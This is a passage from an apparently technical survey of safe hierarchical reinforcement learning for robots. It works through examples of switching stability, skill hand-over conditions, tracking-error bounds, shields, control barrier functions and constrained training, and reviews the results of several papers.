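- **One Lyapunov function for all controllers.** If a single function falls under every controller, the system is stable however the high level switches. Lin and Antsaklis report that for linear systems the converse also holds, so a system that is stable under arbitrary switching always has such a function. Controllers A and B have none.
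- **A minimum time between switches.** If every controller is exponentially stable, a long enough wait guarantees stability. For A and B, a wait of 11.6 seconds is enough, because by then the decay outweighs any growth from the last switch.
- **Limits on where switches can happen.** *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2026) studies a similar pair of linear systems that is unstable under arbitrary switching. The pair becomes stable when the system may switch only inside two small boxes, one for each direction of switching.

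A long wait between switches conflicts with the interruption rule from the theory of options and slows the response to disturbances. Lin and Antsaklis describe a milder condition that sets a minimum only on the average time between switches, which allows occasional quick ones.

Testing a few regular schedules can't replace a proof. *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) constructs a two-dimensional system that is exponentially stable under every repeating schedule but is not uniformly asymptotically stable under arbitrary switching.

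In the example with A and B, the direction of motion jumps at every switch, but a combination of stable skills can be unstable even without such jumps. *Instability in the Simplest Class of Continuous Switched Linear Systems* (Carmona, Freire and colleagues, 2005) studies pairs of stable linear systems that agree at the boundary where they meet, so the motion changes smoothly. In two dimensions such a combination is always stable, but in three dimensions it can be unstable.

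### A safe subgoal with an unsafe path

A hierarchy can also fail without switching skills. Suppose the delivery robot must stay more than a metre from the stairwell, and the high level sets a subgoal 1.2 metres from it, which is in the safe set. If the low level drives towards the subgoal at 1.5 metres per second and starts braking only when it arrives, decelerating at 2 metres per second squared, the robot overshoots by 56 centimetres and stops 64 centimetres from the stairwell.

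*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a mobile robot accelerates too hard on its way to a safe subgoal. Its method therefore also trains the low-level policy to avoid danger, by simulating several of that policy's steps in a learned model.

### The hand-over condition

Unsafe switches and unsafe paths both disappear if the skills meet two conditions. Let $C$ be the safe set. For each skill $i$, let $I_i$ be the set of states in which it may start and $E_i$ the set of states in which it can stop.

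1. From every state in $I_i$, skill $i$ keeps the system in $C$ for as long as it runs, including the state in which it stops.
2. For every skill $j$ that the high level may choose after skill $i$, $E_i \subseteq I_j$. In words, every state in which one skill can stop is a safe starting state for the next. This is the hand-over condition.

If the system begins in a start state of its first skill, it stays safe forever. The first skill keeps the system in $C$ and stops in a start state of the second skill, which then keeps it in $C$ and stops in a start state of the third. By induction, the system stays in $C$ through any number of skills, in any order that the condition allows. The high-level policy can be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as it chooses only among the permitted skills.

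The proof does not require a skill to finish, so it guarantees safety but not success.

In the car example, the start set of "turn" consists of the combinations of speed and distance that satisfy $v^2 \le 100 + 10d$. "Drive fast" must therefore end at least 80 metres before the bend. With a safe set of radius 10, controllers A and B are each safe when started within about 3.3 of the origin. The first switch, at a distance of 3, meets this condition, but the second, at a distance of 9, does not.

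*Experience-Guided Initiation Search for Learned Skills in Skill Composition* (2026) traces the hand-over condition to older reinforcement learning work on the start sets and stopping rules of options, and on skill chaining, in which an agent learns skills that end in the start sets of later skills. Many designers let every option start anywhere. This formally satisfies the condition, but they then have to prove that each skill is safe from every state.

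*Rapid On-Robot Learning for Dynamic Manipulation Skills* (2026) describes a practical example of the condition, a juggling robot that alternates between throws and catches. Before it juggles, its designers compute a set of transition states that the robot can move between without breaking its physical limits. The set is defined by a list of linear inequalities, and the planner may end a skill only inside it. Checking that each joint is within its limits at the moment of transition is not enough, for the same reason that checking the car's current speed is not enough. The set guarantees that a feasible movement exists, but not that the robot has time to complete it, so the robot can still miss a catch.

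Learned skills rarely succeed every time, so researchers often describe their success with probabilities. *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* (2026) defines a policy's success region as the starting observations from which it reaches its subgoal with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. Combining skills reliably requires each skill to start inside its success region. If the agent's estimate of the region is too large, it uses skills where they fail, and if the estimate is too small, it rejects skills that would have worked.

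A skill can reach its subgoal by an unsafe path. A reach-avoid specification, which *VeRecycle* (2025) defines for a single policy, covers both reaching the goal and staying safe on the way. It requires that from every state in a start set, the policy reaches a target set without entering an unsafe state, with probability at least $\rho$. If each skill's target set lies inside the next skill's start set, a chain of $K$ skills succeeds with probability at least $\rho^K$. With 20 skills at 99% each, the guarantee for the chain is about 82%. Guaranteeing 99% for the chain requires 99.95% for each skill. Proving that a policy meets even one such specification is difficult when the policy is a neural network.

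Many robotics projects therefore use training to make hand-overs reliable. *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026) runs the trained first skill many times in simulation and stores the state at the end of each successful run. It then trains the second skill from starting states drawn at random from this set, and repeats the process for each later skill. This makes failures at hand-overs less likely, but the stored states are only a sample of $E_i$. The next skill may never have trained from a rare end state, so the induction argument does not apply.

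### Is a verified skill library "decomposition alone"?

A skill library that meets both conditions guarantees safety without a shield or other runtime check on individual actions. Whether decomposition alone provides this safety depends on how "alone" is defined.

On one reading, it does count, because the running system consists only of a high-level policy and its skills, and the division into skills makes the proof possible. A designer can verify each skill separately and add a new one by checking only that skill and its hand-overs, leaving the rest of the proof unchanged. *Skill Composition for Legged Robot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a related argument for walking robots, proposing a dedicated component that takes the robot from whatever state one skill leaves it in to a state from which the next can take over. Safety conditions could be stated and checked in this component,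 which would be easier to check than one controller that does everything. The paper presents this as a possible benefit of good composition methods.

On the other reading, the designer has moved enforcement from runtime to design time. The designer verifies the skills and restricts the hand-overs to make the system safe, so these steps count as explicit enforcement as defined earlier. Controllers A and B support this reading because they form a hierarchy with the same structure as a verified library, yet the system is unsafe without a restriction on switching. The juggling robot's planner even applies its restriction while the robot runs.

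The second reading better explains what causes the safety. Removing the checks removes the guarantee even if the hierarchy stays, but a flat policy that keeps the checks can still have the guarantee, because the same induction works. If every action from a safe state leads to another safe state, a system that starts safe stays safe. This is the hand-over condition for skills that last one step. A hierarchy can still make the proof much easier, because each part is smaller.

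The same issue arises when an agent combines skills logically instead of running them in sequence. In one existing method, an agent that has learned the values of two tasks pursues both at once by using the smaller of the two values for each action. This covers reaching goals but not avoiding dangerous regions. *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Leahy, Mann and Serlin, 2023) adds avoidance to this method through penalties during training. Its proofs assume a world without randomness, where the size of the penalty determines how many extra steps the agent will take to avoid a bad region. Even with the penalties, one version of the method enters undesirable regions if no route to the goal avoids them.

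### When the low level tracks imperfectly

The induction argument treats a skill as either safe or unsafe from a given state. In a cascade system, the inner loop usually follows the outer loop's commands only approximately, so a useful guarantee should depend on the tracking error. Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026) prove such a guarantee in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*.

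Their main example is a drone. Its outer state $S_t$ is its position and velocity, and its inner state $X_t$ is its tilt and rate of rotation. The high-level policy learns in a simplified simulation in which the drone takes on any commanded inner state $X^*_t$ instantly. On the full drone, a low-level controller has to produce that inner state. If the policy is safe in the simplified simulation, how safe is it on the full drone? The answer is

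$$\Pr(\text{safe up to time } T) \;\ge\; 1 - \delta - \frac{L\,(e_0 + \beta D)}{1-\alpha}.$$

The safe set restricts only the outer state, for example by keeping the drone out of certain areas. The first part of the bound, $1-\delta$, comes from training, where the policy must keep its expected number of unsafe steps in the simplified simulation below $\delta$. Its probability of ever being unsafe there is therefore also at most $\delta$.

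The rest of the bound covers the difference between the simplified simulation and the full drone. The proof needs three assumptions about how they are related:

- The drone's position and velocity do not affect how its tilt changes. A gust that tilts the drone only in one part of the room would break this assumption.
- If the drone has exactly the commanded inner state, its position and velocity change just as they do in the simplified simulation.
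- Both systems start from the same distribution of positions and velocities.

The constant $L$ measures how sensitive the drone's movement is to tracking errors. If the inner state differs from the command by $z$, the probability of any outcome for the next position and velocity changes by at most $Lz$. This bound requires some randomness in the motion, such as noise from the air, because without it even a tiny tilt error leads to a different next state with certainty.

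The tracking error $e_t$ is the average distance between $X_t$ and $X^*_t$. Rabiei and colleagues assume that the low-level controller satisfies

$$e_t \le \alpha e_{t-1} + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X^*_t - X^*_{t-1}\rVert.$$

Here $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the error that can remain after one step, and $\beta$ is how much error a change of command adds. The initial error is $e_0$, and $D$ is a limit on the total expected change in the commands over the flight.

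The bound follows from a thought experiment in which the simplified simulation and the full drone run side by side, with their random events matched to keep them together as long as possible. At each step, they separate with probability at most $L$ times the current tracking error, and this bound averages $Le_t$. The probability that they ever separate is therefore at most $L$ times the sum of the errors $e_t$.

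The initial error contributes at most $e_0(1 + \alpha + \alpha^2 + \dots) = e_0/(1-\alpha)$ to that sum. Each change of command adds an error of $\beta$ times its size, which fades in the same way, so all the changes together contribute at most $\beta D/(1-\alpha)$. As long as the two systems stay together, the drone is safe whenever the simulation is. Adding the probability that the simulation is unsafe to the probability that the systems separate gives the bound.

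The published proof defines the mismatch at each step as the worst case over all states and commands, then bounds it by the average tracking error. That step does not strictly follow, because the worst case can exceed the average. The side-by-side argument reaches the same bound using only the average.

Suppose $\delta = 0.025$, $L = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.2$, $e_0 = 0.02$ and $D = 0.4$. These values are invented, and they make $e_0 + \beta D$ equal to 0.1. If the controller halves its error at every step, so that $\alpha = 0.5$, the bound is

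$$1 - 0.025 - \frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5} = 0.875.$$

With a slower controller that keeps 90% of its error after each step, the bound falls to 0.475. If the commands also change more, so that $D = 2$, the formula gives −1.125. The drone may still fly safely in that case, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

Rabiei and colleagues suggest using a stricter $\delta$ in training to make up for tracking errors, but this helps only up to a point. With $\alpha = 0.5$, even a policy that is never unsafe in the simulation gets a guarantee of only 0.9. Reaching 0.95 requires better tracking or steadier commands. For example, $D = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$ would be enough.

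Long flights also weaken the bound because $D$ adds up the changes in the commands over all steps. If the commands change by 0.01 per step on average, $D$ reaches 0.4 after 40 steps. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the bound reaches zero after about 480 steps, or 24 seconds at the 20 steps per second in their experiment.

That experiment used a simulated drone moving in a vertical plane. The drone had to fly to a target at a horizontal position of 9 metres, and any horizontal overshoot was a violation. Rabiei and colleagues trained one policy in the simplified simulation and combined it with low-level controllers that differed in speed and damping. They tested each controller setting from 100 starting conditions.

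Failures occurred only with slow, weakly damped controllers (those with a natural frequency of at most 5 radians per second and a damping ratio of at most 0.6). These controllers also had the highest average tilt error, as one would expect from the theorem.

The experiment supports the trend but does not test the value of the bound, because Rabiei and colleagues did not measure $L$, $\alpha$, $\beta$ or $D$. The training also used a weaker constraint than the theorem requires, because it divided the discounted cost by the number of steps before comparing it with $\delta = 0.025$. Without discounting, this would allow five unsafe steps in a 200-step flight, whereas the theorem allows an average of 0.025 unsafe steps per flight.

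In this bound, all of the initial safety, $1-\delta$, comes from the constraint in training, a form of explicit enforcement. Splitting the policy into two levels only subtracts from that safety, but it lets the high-level policy learn in a much simpler simulation.

### Learned room policies and a computed planner

The drone has one high-level policy and one low-level controller. *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2025) addresses a larger problem, in which an agent has many learned skills and needs a guarantee for the whole sequence. The paper notes that hierarchical reinforcement learning generally lacks such guarantees.

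In their example, a robot delivers a package in a warehouse with moving obstacles. The designer supplies a map of which rooms connect, but nobody knows exactly how things move inside each room. For each exit of each room, the robot learns a policy for leaving by that exit without entering a bad state, such as a collision. When the robot enters a room, a high-level planner chooses an exit and runs the matching policy.

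To choose well, the planner needs to know how likely each policy is to succeed. *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, identifies two obstacles to estimating this probability. The policies are neural networks too large for formal planning methods, and the probabilities inside the rooms are unknown.

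The solution is to learn a small, finite model of each room at the same time as its policies. A neural network maps every real state to one of the model's states, and the policy chooses its action based on that model state. Because the model is finite, a computer can calculate each policy's value in it exactly. The value is the probability of leaving by the right exit without entering a bad state, with an exit after $j$ steps weighted by $\gamma^j$ so that slower exits count for less.

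The guarantee depends on how closely the model matches the real room. Delgrange and colleagues measure this with a transition loss $L_P$, the average difference between the model's probabilities for the next state and the real ones. They prove that the real and calculated values of a policy differ by at most

$$\frac{L_P \times \text{average episode length}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The robot can estimate an upper limit on $L_P$ from simulation. About 15,000 sampled steps are enough for this limit to hold with a margin of 0.01 at 95% confidence. Guarantees that hold up to a stated error and with a stated confidence are called "probably approximately correct".

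The planner then works on a much smaller problem, in which each state is a doorway the robot has just come through and each action is a choice of exit. It uses the policy's value from that doorway as the probability of success. Values multiply along a route because discounts do, so two rooms that each take three steps give $\gamma^3 \times \gamma^3 = \gamma^6$. The state has to include the door the robot came in by, since the same exit policy may be safe from one door and lead to a bad state from another. The method calculates how likely each hand-over is to succeed and plans accordingly, so it doesn't require every hand-over to be safe.

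A room's policy and model learn from one set of starting states, but the planner may send the robot through the doors in different proportions. A model that is accurate on average in training could then be inaccurate where the robot goes. The final theorem handles this by adding a second loss for errors in the model of how the robot enters each room. It also assumes that training in each room covers every state the robot keeps visiting under the complete controller. Then small losses in the separate rooms imply a small error for the whole route.

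The theorem also assumes that the map is correct, that the robot can train in a simulator that eventually resets every episode, and that the learned model never confuses a bad state or a target with any other state. The last assumption is demanding for a robot that sees through a camera, because the network must recognise every collision correctly.

Delgrange and colleagues tested the method in a grid world and in a map for the video game Doom, both with moving enemies. The estimated limits on $L_P$ were between 0.48 and 0.78 in the grid world and between 0.32 and 0.48 in Doom. With $\gamma = 0.99$, even the smallest of these gives a possible error of at least 32 in a value that cannot exceed 1, so the theorem guaranteed nothing in these tests. The limits are this high partly because the estimate counts randomness as error. For example, if a perfect model gives two outcomes a probability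 of one half each, the estimated loss is 0.5 although the true loss is zero.

The models may therefore be more accurate than the guarantee suggests, as they were in Doom. With 8 enemies at the start, the predicted value was 0.242 and the measured value was 0.234. With 20 enemies, the model predicted 0.087 and the measured value was 0.069. The grid-world models were much less accurate. In one test with nine rooms, the predicted value was 0.43 and the measured value was 0.01. Delgrange and colleagues consider this consistent because the prediction lies between the measured value and the undiscounted success rate of 70%, but a planner relying on it would greatly overestimate the discounted value.

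An accurate prediction does not make a controller safe. The controller reached its goal in 89% of Doom runs with 8 initial enemies, but in only 39% with 20. In a 49-room grid world with 47 enemies, it succeeded in fewer than 3% of runs. The planner finds the best route that the available policies allow, but that route is still dangerous if those policies often fail.

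## Shields, barrier functions and constrained training at each level

Delgrange and colleagues' warehouse planner cannot correct a skill that is about to cause a collision, but explicit enforcement can. A shield or control barrier function changes unsafe actions while the robot runs, and constrained training changes the policy beforehand. Each can be used at either level of a hierarchy or in a flat policy.

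### How a shield works

A shield needs a rule about what must never happen and a model of how the world can respond to each action. A computer uses these to work out in advance which actions are safe in each state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Up to 2 litres a second flow in while a valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time. Opening it at 95 litres breaks no rule immediately, but 6 litres could flow in over the next three seconds and make the tank overflow. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres.

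*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes how to compute a shield by working backwards from the unsafe states. The algorithm lists those states, then repeatedly adds every state from which the environment could force the system into a listed state, whatever the agent does, until the list stops growing. The remaining states form the winning region. From each of them, at least one action is certain to keep the system in the region, and the shield allows only such actions. If the model covers everything that can happen in the real world, a shielded system that starts in the winning region never reaches an unsafe state, however bad its policy is.

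A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe. Pre-shields need a learning algorithm that can restrict its choices to the list, while post-shields work with any policy, even one that has finished training. However, a policy that trains behind a post-shield may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, because the shield always replaces them. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore keep the shield running after training.

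### A shield that looks one second ahead

A shield can check every action and still fail if it checks for the wrong thing. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 60 metres from a wall. Its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs $20^2/(2 \times 5) = 40$ metres to stop. Once a second, a simple shield predicts the car's position one second later and brakes only if the car would have hit the wall by then.

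At 60 metres, the shield predicts that the car will be 40 metres from the wall and lets it continue. At 40 metres, it predicts 20 and again lets the car continue, although the car must brake now to stop in time. At 20 metres, it predicts a collision and applies full brakes. The car hits the wall at $\sqrt{20^2 - 2 \times 5 \times 20}$, or about 14 metres per second.

*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, with an agent at position 3 on a line and an obstacle at position 7. If the agent keeps its speed, it reaches position 5 without a collision, but from there it will collide within two steps even if it brakes.

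The shield can avoid this without predicting further ahead by checking whether the car will still be able to stop one second later. It will if its speed $v$ and distance $d$ from the wall at that time satisfy $v^2 \le 10d$. At 60 metres the check passes, because a second later the car will have 40 metres left, which is just enough to stop. At 40 metres the check fails, so the shield brakes and the car stops at the wall. The states that satisfy the inequality are the winning region for this car.

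### Control barrier functions

The state of a car changes continuously, so a computer can't list every state. A control barrier function describes the safe states with a formula instead. Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2025), in *HMARL-CBF*, use the standard form, in which the state changes at the rate $f(s) + g(s)a$. Here $f(s)$ is the change that happens whatever the agent does, and $g(s)a$ is the effect of action $a$. The barrier function $b(s)$ is zero or more in safe states and negative elsewhere. Every action has to satisfy

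$$\nabla b(s) \cdot \big(f(s) + g(s)a\big) + \alpha(b(s)) \ge 0.$$

The first term is the rate at which $b$ changes. The function $\alpha$ increases with $b$ and is zero at $b = 0$, so $b$ may fall quickly when it is large, more slowly as it shrinks, and not at all once it reaches zero. A system that starts with $b \ge 0$ and always obeys the condition therefore stays safe.

For the car, a suitable function is $b = d - v^2/10$, the distance left over after an emergency stop. If $a$ is the car's acceleration, $b$ changes at the rate $-v - va/5$. With $\alpha(b) = b$, the condition at 20 metres per second and 60 metres from the wall is

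$$-20 - 4a + 20 \ge 0, \quad \text{or} \quad a \le 0.$$

The car may hold its speed but not accelerate. At the same speed and 50 metres from the wall, it would have to brake at 2.5 metres per second squared, and at 40 metres it would have to brake fully.

A filter enforces the condition by solving a small optimisation problem at every step. It finds the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed:

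$$\min_{a} \; \lVert a - a_{\text{policy}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to the barrier condition.}$$

If the policy outputs an acceleration of 1 at 60 metres, the filter changes it to 0. The filter leaves an acceleration of −3 unchanged. Because the condition is linear in $a$, a computer can solve the problem fast enough to control a moving robot.

The choice of $b$ matters as much as the choice of check did for the shield. If $b = d$, its rate of change is $-v$, so the acceleration does not appear in the condition, and the condition cannot determine how hard to brake. Engineers solve this with a function that includes the stopping distance, as above, or with "higher-order" barrier functions, which also constrain how the rate of change itself changes.

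### Training with a Lagrange multiplier

Constrained training leaves the robot's actions alone at runtime. The usual method turns the constrained problem, with its budget $d$ on expected cost, into an ordinary reward problem with an adjustable penalty. If $J_R$ is the policy's expected return and $J_C$ its expected cost, training looks for

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \max_{\pi} \; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big).$$

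The multiplier $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each unit of cost. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy with $\lambda$ fixed and updating $\lambda \leftarrow \max(0, \lambda + \eta(J_C - d))$, where $\eta$ is a step size. The penalty rises when the policy's cost $J_C$ exceeds the budget $d$ and falls when the cost is under budget. This removes the need to pick a penalty weight by hand, but somebody still has to choose the budget.

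Suppose the delivery robot has a budget of 0.15 falls per crossing. The short way past the stairs has an expected return of 0.336 and a 30% chance of a fall, and the detour has a return of 0.314 and no falls. The short way is better only if the penalty per fall is below about 0.074. (The penalty in the earlier example was higher, just over 0.1, because that example discounted falls.) The best policy within the budget takes the short way on about half of all crossings and the detour on the rest. This policy meets the constraint exactly, but the robot still falls down the stairs in 15% of crossings.

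That mixture is also hard to reach. If the penalty for falling is slightly too low, the short way is always best, and if it is slightly too high, the detour is always best, so training can swing between the two. Ahmad and colleagues list instability, slow convergence and sensitivity to settings as known problems with this kind of training. The robot must also experience some falls during training before it can learn their consequences.

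### Where to put them in a hierarchy

A high-level policy trained with a cost constraint learns to avoid subgoals that have led to danger, but the constraint does not change how the low-level policy reaches the remaining subgoals. If the constraint is on the low-level policy instead, that policy learns to steer around danger, but the high-level policy may keep setting subgoals on the far side of it. Budgets for separate skills also add up, so if each skill has an expected cost of at most 2.5 from any starting state, a sequence of ten skills can have an expected cost of up to 25.

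A filter on subgoals checks one point at each high-level decision, so it would have approved the subgoal in the earlier example where the robot overshot and stopped too close to the stairwell. To cover the path too, the filter needs a limit on what the low level can do along the way. If the robot never strays more than 30 centimetres from the straight line to its subgoal, the filter can reject every subgoal whose line passes within 1.3 metres of the stairwell. The agents in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise choose only at certain decision states, so a shield that checks only those choices has to account for everything that could happen before the next one.

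A filter on basic actions checks every step, so its guarantee doesn't depend on either policy. But it can stop the robot from making progress. Suppose the high level sets a subgoal directly across the stairwell and the low level drives straight at it. A barrier function keeps the robot at least a metre away by limiting its speed towards the opening to $d - 1$ metres per second, where $d$ is its distance from the opening in metres. The robot may move at half a metre per second at 1.5 metres, but only at a tenth at 1.1 metres, and it almost stops near one metre. At its next decision, the high level observes nearly the same state and may well choose the same subgoal. The robot then stays where it is and doesn't make its delivery.

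Koenighofer and colleagues explain why a shield can't easily stop a robot from waiting forever. A shield enforces a rule that something bad never happens, and no finite wait proves that the robot will never arrive. If the shield forces progress, it may do so just before the agent would have moved by itself. A designer can instead give each skill a time limit and train the high-level policy with the filter running, so that the policy learns that the robot can't reach some subgoals.

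### Barrier functions in the low level

Ahmad and colleagues built such a system for simulated traffic with many cars. Each car's high-level policy picks a skill, such as cruising at the current speed for a fixed distance, and the skill ends when it is complete or its time runs out. The low level solves an optimisation problem at every step, and a neural network supplies some of the problem's coefficients. Keeping clear of other cars and the road edge is a hard constraint, while progress towards the end of the skill is a soft one, so the car gives up progress when the two conflict.

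By their theorem, the whole system is safe if the barrier conditions hold at every step. All skills obey the same conditions, so the state where one skill stops is also a safe start for the next, as the hand-over condition requires. The guarantee requires an accurate enough model of the cars and an optimisation problem that always has a solution. It also assumes that each constraint already holds when it first applies, for example when another car comes into view.

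The table gives the share of cars that succeeded in five road layouts. It includes versions of the system with some parts removed, and two flat methods from other researchers. CoPo trains cars to coordinate, and MAPPO-Lagrangian uses constrained training.

| | Merging | Intersection | Roundabout | Bottleneck | Tollgate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 99% | 97% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Random choice of skills | 94% | 86% | 68% | 65% | 91% |
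| Skills without barrier functions | 0% | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Barrier functions with fixed coefficients | 52% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Flat policy with penalties | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 34% | 8% | 2% | 6% | 0% |
| CoPo | 48% | 73% | 80% | 75% | 0% |

Most cars with intact skills succeeded even when they chose skills at random, so the low level accounts for most of the result. Without barrier functions, the hierarchy almost always failed, but that version also used a different type of controller, so the missing barrier functions may not explain the whole drop. The version with fixed coefficients kept the barrier functions and still failed in four layouts, so success here requires more than safety constraints.

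The results are less informative about the value of the hierarchy. The flat policy with penalties never succeeded, but CoPo, which is also flat, reached success rates of 73% to 80% in three layouts. Ahmad and colleagues did not test a flat policy with barrier functions, which would have shown how much the hierarchy adds.

### A planner with a learned Lyapunov function

Barrier functions need a model of the robot. *HiSaRL* (Xiong, Agarwal and Jagannathan, 2022) replaces that model with a Lyapunov function learned from data. A conventional planner draws a path across a map as a series of subgoals, and a learned controller drives the robot from one to the next. The Lyapunov function $V$ is a neural network trained to be zero at the subgoal, positive elsewhere, and lower after every step the controller takes. If $V$ has these properties, a robot that starts where $V$ is below some constant $c$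 never leaves that region while heading for the subgoal.

Both levels use the region. The planner rejects any subgoal whose region touches an obstacle, to allow for how far the controller may stray. At runtime, a monitor checks whether the robot is still in the region around its last subgoal or has entered the region around the next one. If the robot is in neither, the monitor sends it back to the last subgoal. This needs no separate emergency controller, but the same controller must return the robot from just outside the region, where the Lyapunov function no longer guarantees anything.

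The learned function broke its required properties in up to 0.3% of test transitions, and the method gives no verifiable guarantee. Xiong and colleagues also fed the controller false readings chosen to push the robot off its path. The robot would hit an obstacle if it strayed 30 centimetres, but it never strayed more than 15 centimetres while the monitor had correct readings. When they corrupted the monitor's readings too, the first collisions occurred with errors of 4 centimetres on 60% of steps. A monitor that shares its sensors with the policy can therefore fail at the same time as the policy.

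In a follow-up, *Model-free Neural Lyapunov Control for Safe Robot Navigation*, Xiong, Eappen and colleagues trained the controller and the Lyapunov function together. They compared the result with two kinds of flat policy, one trained with a penalty and one with a constraint on expected cost, and with the same policies following a planner's waypoints. They tested four simulated robots on three maps, with 100 runs of each combination.

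Adding the planner without a monitor increased the share of runs with a violation in 19 of 24 comparisons. Some of that increase came from robots that had previously stayed out of danger by hardly moving. For instance, the flat penalty-trained four-legged robot had violations in only 4% of runs on the medium map, but it never reached the goal. In other cases the planner made the robot both less safe and less successful. On the smallest map, the penalty-trained sweeping robot's share of runs with a violation rose from 13% to 27%, and it reached the goal less often.

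The system with the Lyapunov monitor had violations in 0% to 8% of runs and reached the goal in at least 92%. It was usually slower, taking 235 steps on average compared with 121 for the flat sweeping robot. Its controller was also trained differently from the others, so the monitor may not explain all of the improvement.

### When enforcement fails

The guarantee of a shield or barrier function is only as reliable as its model. Suppose a wet road halves the car's deceleration, so that stopping from 20 metres per second takes 80 metres instead of the 40 in the corrected shield's model. The shield still brakes 40 metres from the wall, and the car hits it at 14 metres per second, as fast as with the shield that had a one-second lookahead. Errors in perception have the same effect. Koenighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep the system out of states labelled "collision" but can't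 ensure that a camera system recognises an obstacle.

A filter also needs a safe action to fall back on. If a gust pushes a drone out of the winning region, no action is certain to be safe. The usual choices are a preset action, such as landing, or the least risky action available, which Rieder and colleagues use, but neither restores the guarantee. Even braking, the obvious fallback for a car, is dangerous with a lorry close behind. In a barrier-function filter, the constraints for the car in front and the lorry behind can then conflict, leaving the optimisation problem without a solution.

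A shield that guards against every possible response of the environment may rule out much useful behaviour. Koenighofer and colleagues trained a simulated drone to deliver a package past buildings, with a 5% chance at each step that wind would push it off course. A shield that allowed no risk sent the drone on a long detour. Shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk over the next 20 steps let the drone fly between the buildings. It learned faster and earned more reward with these shields than with the strictest one or none.

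Such a threshold does not limit the total risk, because the shield assesses each action as if the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards. Suppose the threshold is 10% and a shortcut carries an 8% risk each time the agent takes it. The shield allows it every time, and after four uses the chance of an accident is $1 - 0.92^4$, or about 28%.

### The same filters on a flat policy

None of these mechanisms requires a hierarchy. Alshiekh and colleagues designed their shields for ordinary agents that choose one action at a time, the barrier condition depends only on the state and the action, and Lagrangian training is standard for flat policies. A hierarchy lets the designer choose the level at which to enforce constraints.

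Adding a filter changes how a policy learns. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) studies flat policies with filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. A designer can treat the filter as part of the environment, so that the agent learns only from what happens after it proposes an action. The designer can also treat the filter as the last layer of the policy and calculate how a change in the proposed action changes the filter's output. The paper proves that the best achievable return is the same either way.

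Both approaches have a problem called action aliasing, in which the filter turns different proposed actions into the same executed action. Suppose a filter limits the delivery robot to 0.5 metres per second and the best speed is 0.3. Proposals of 0.6, 1 and 2 metres per second all become 0.5 and earn the same reward, so a policy that proposes 2 gets no signal that a lower speed would be better. If the filter is part of the environment, an accurate estimate of future reward is the same for all three proposals, but the agent's estimates are never perfect, and their errors can leave it some signal to learn from. If the filter is part of the policy, a small change in any of these proposals has no effect on the output, so the learning signal in that direction is exactly zero, whatever the errors in the reward estimates.

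In experiments on four control tasks, the two approaches gave identical results with A2C, whose policy samples actions from a learned distribution. Markgraf and colleagues had proved that A2C's updates would be the same under both. With TD3, whose policy outputs a single action, treating the filter as part of the environment was clearly better in three tasks and slightly worse in the fourth.

A penalty that grows with the size of the filter's correction restores the missing signal. The best version with the filter inside the policy, given similar additions, always performed at least as well as the penalised alternative but took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

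In a hierarchy, the high level observes only where each skill ends up, so a filter on basic actions is always part of its environment. The same kind of penalty could therefore discourage the high level from setting subgoals that the filter will block, although Markgraf and colleagues tested only flat policies.

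## Experiments on where the advantage of hierarchy comes from

Hierarchical agents have solved tasks on which flat agents made almost no progress. Since a flat policy can represent the same behaviour, the advantage must come from training. Researchers have looked for its source by adding individual components of hierarchical agents to flat agents.

### The benefits that reviewers claim

Klissarov and colleagues list five benefits of hierarchical reinforcement learning. It can help an agent explore, work out which earlier decisions led to a result (credit assignment), reuse skills on new tasks (transfer) and plan over long periods, and it can make behaviour easier for people to interpret. Neither the list nor the discussion of trade-offs that follows it mentions robustness or safety.

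Two of the five benefits, transfer and interpretability, come close to robustness or safety. Transfer amounts to robustness to unfamiliar tasks. Klissarov and colleagues also suggest that interpretability could help people oversee an agent, because a person can follow and correct a plan made of steps like "reach the stairs" more easily than a stream of joint forces. That helps only if somebody is watching and can step in quickly enough. Rigid skills also have drawbacks that count against these benefits. For example, the door-opening skill fails on a stuck door.

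### Four tasks for a simulated ant

The classic attempt to explain the advantage is *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019). It tested agents on four tasks with a simulated four-legged robot called an ant. The ant has to walk to the end of a U-shaped corridor in AntMaze, push an obstacle aside to reach its target in AntPush, and push a small block to a target in AntBlock and AntBlockMaze. Each agent trained for 10 million steps, with five random seeds. The best hierarchical method, HIRO, gave its low-level policy a new position to walk to every 10 steps. It did well on these tasks, while flat agents barely made progress.

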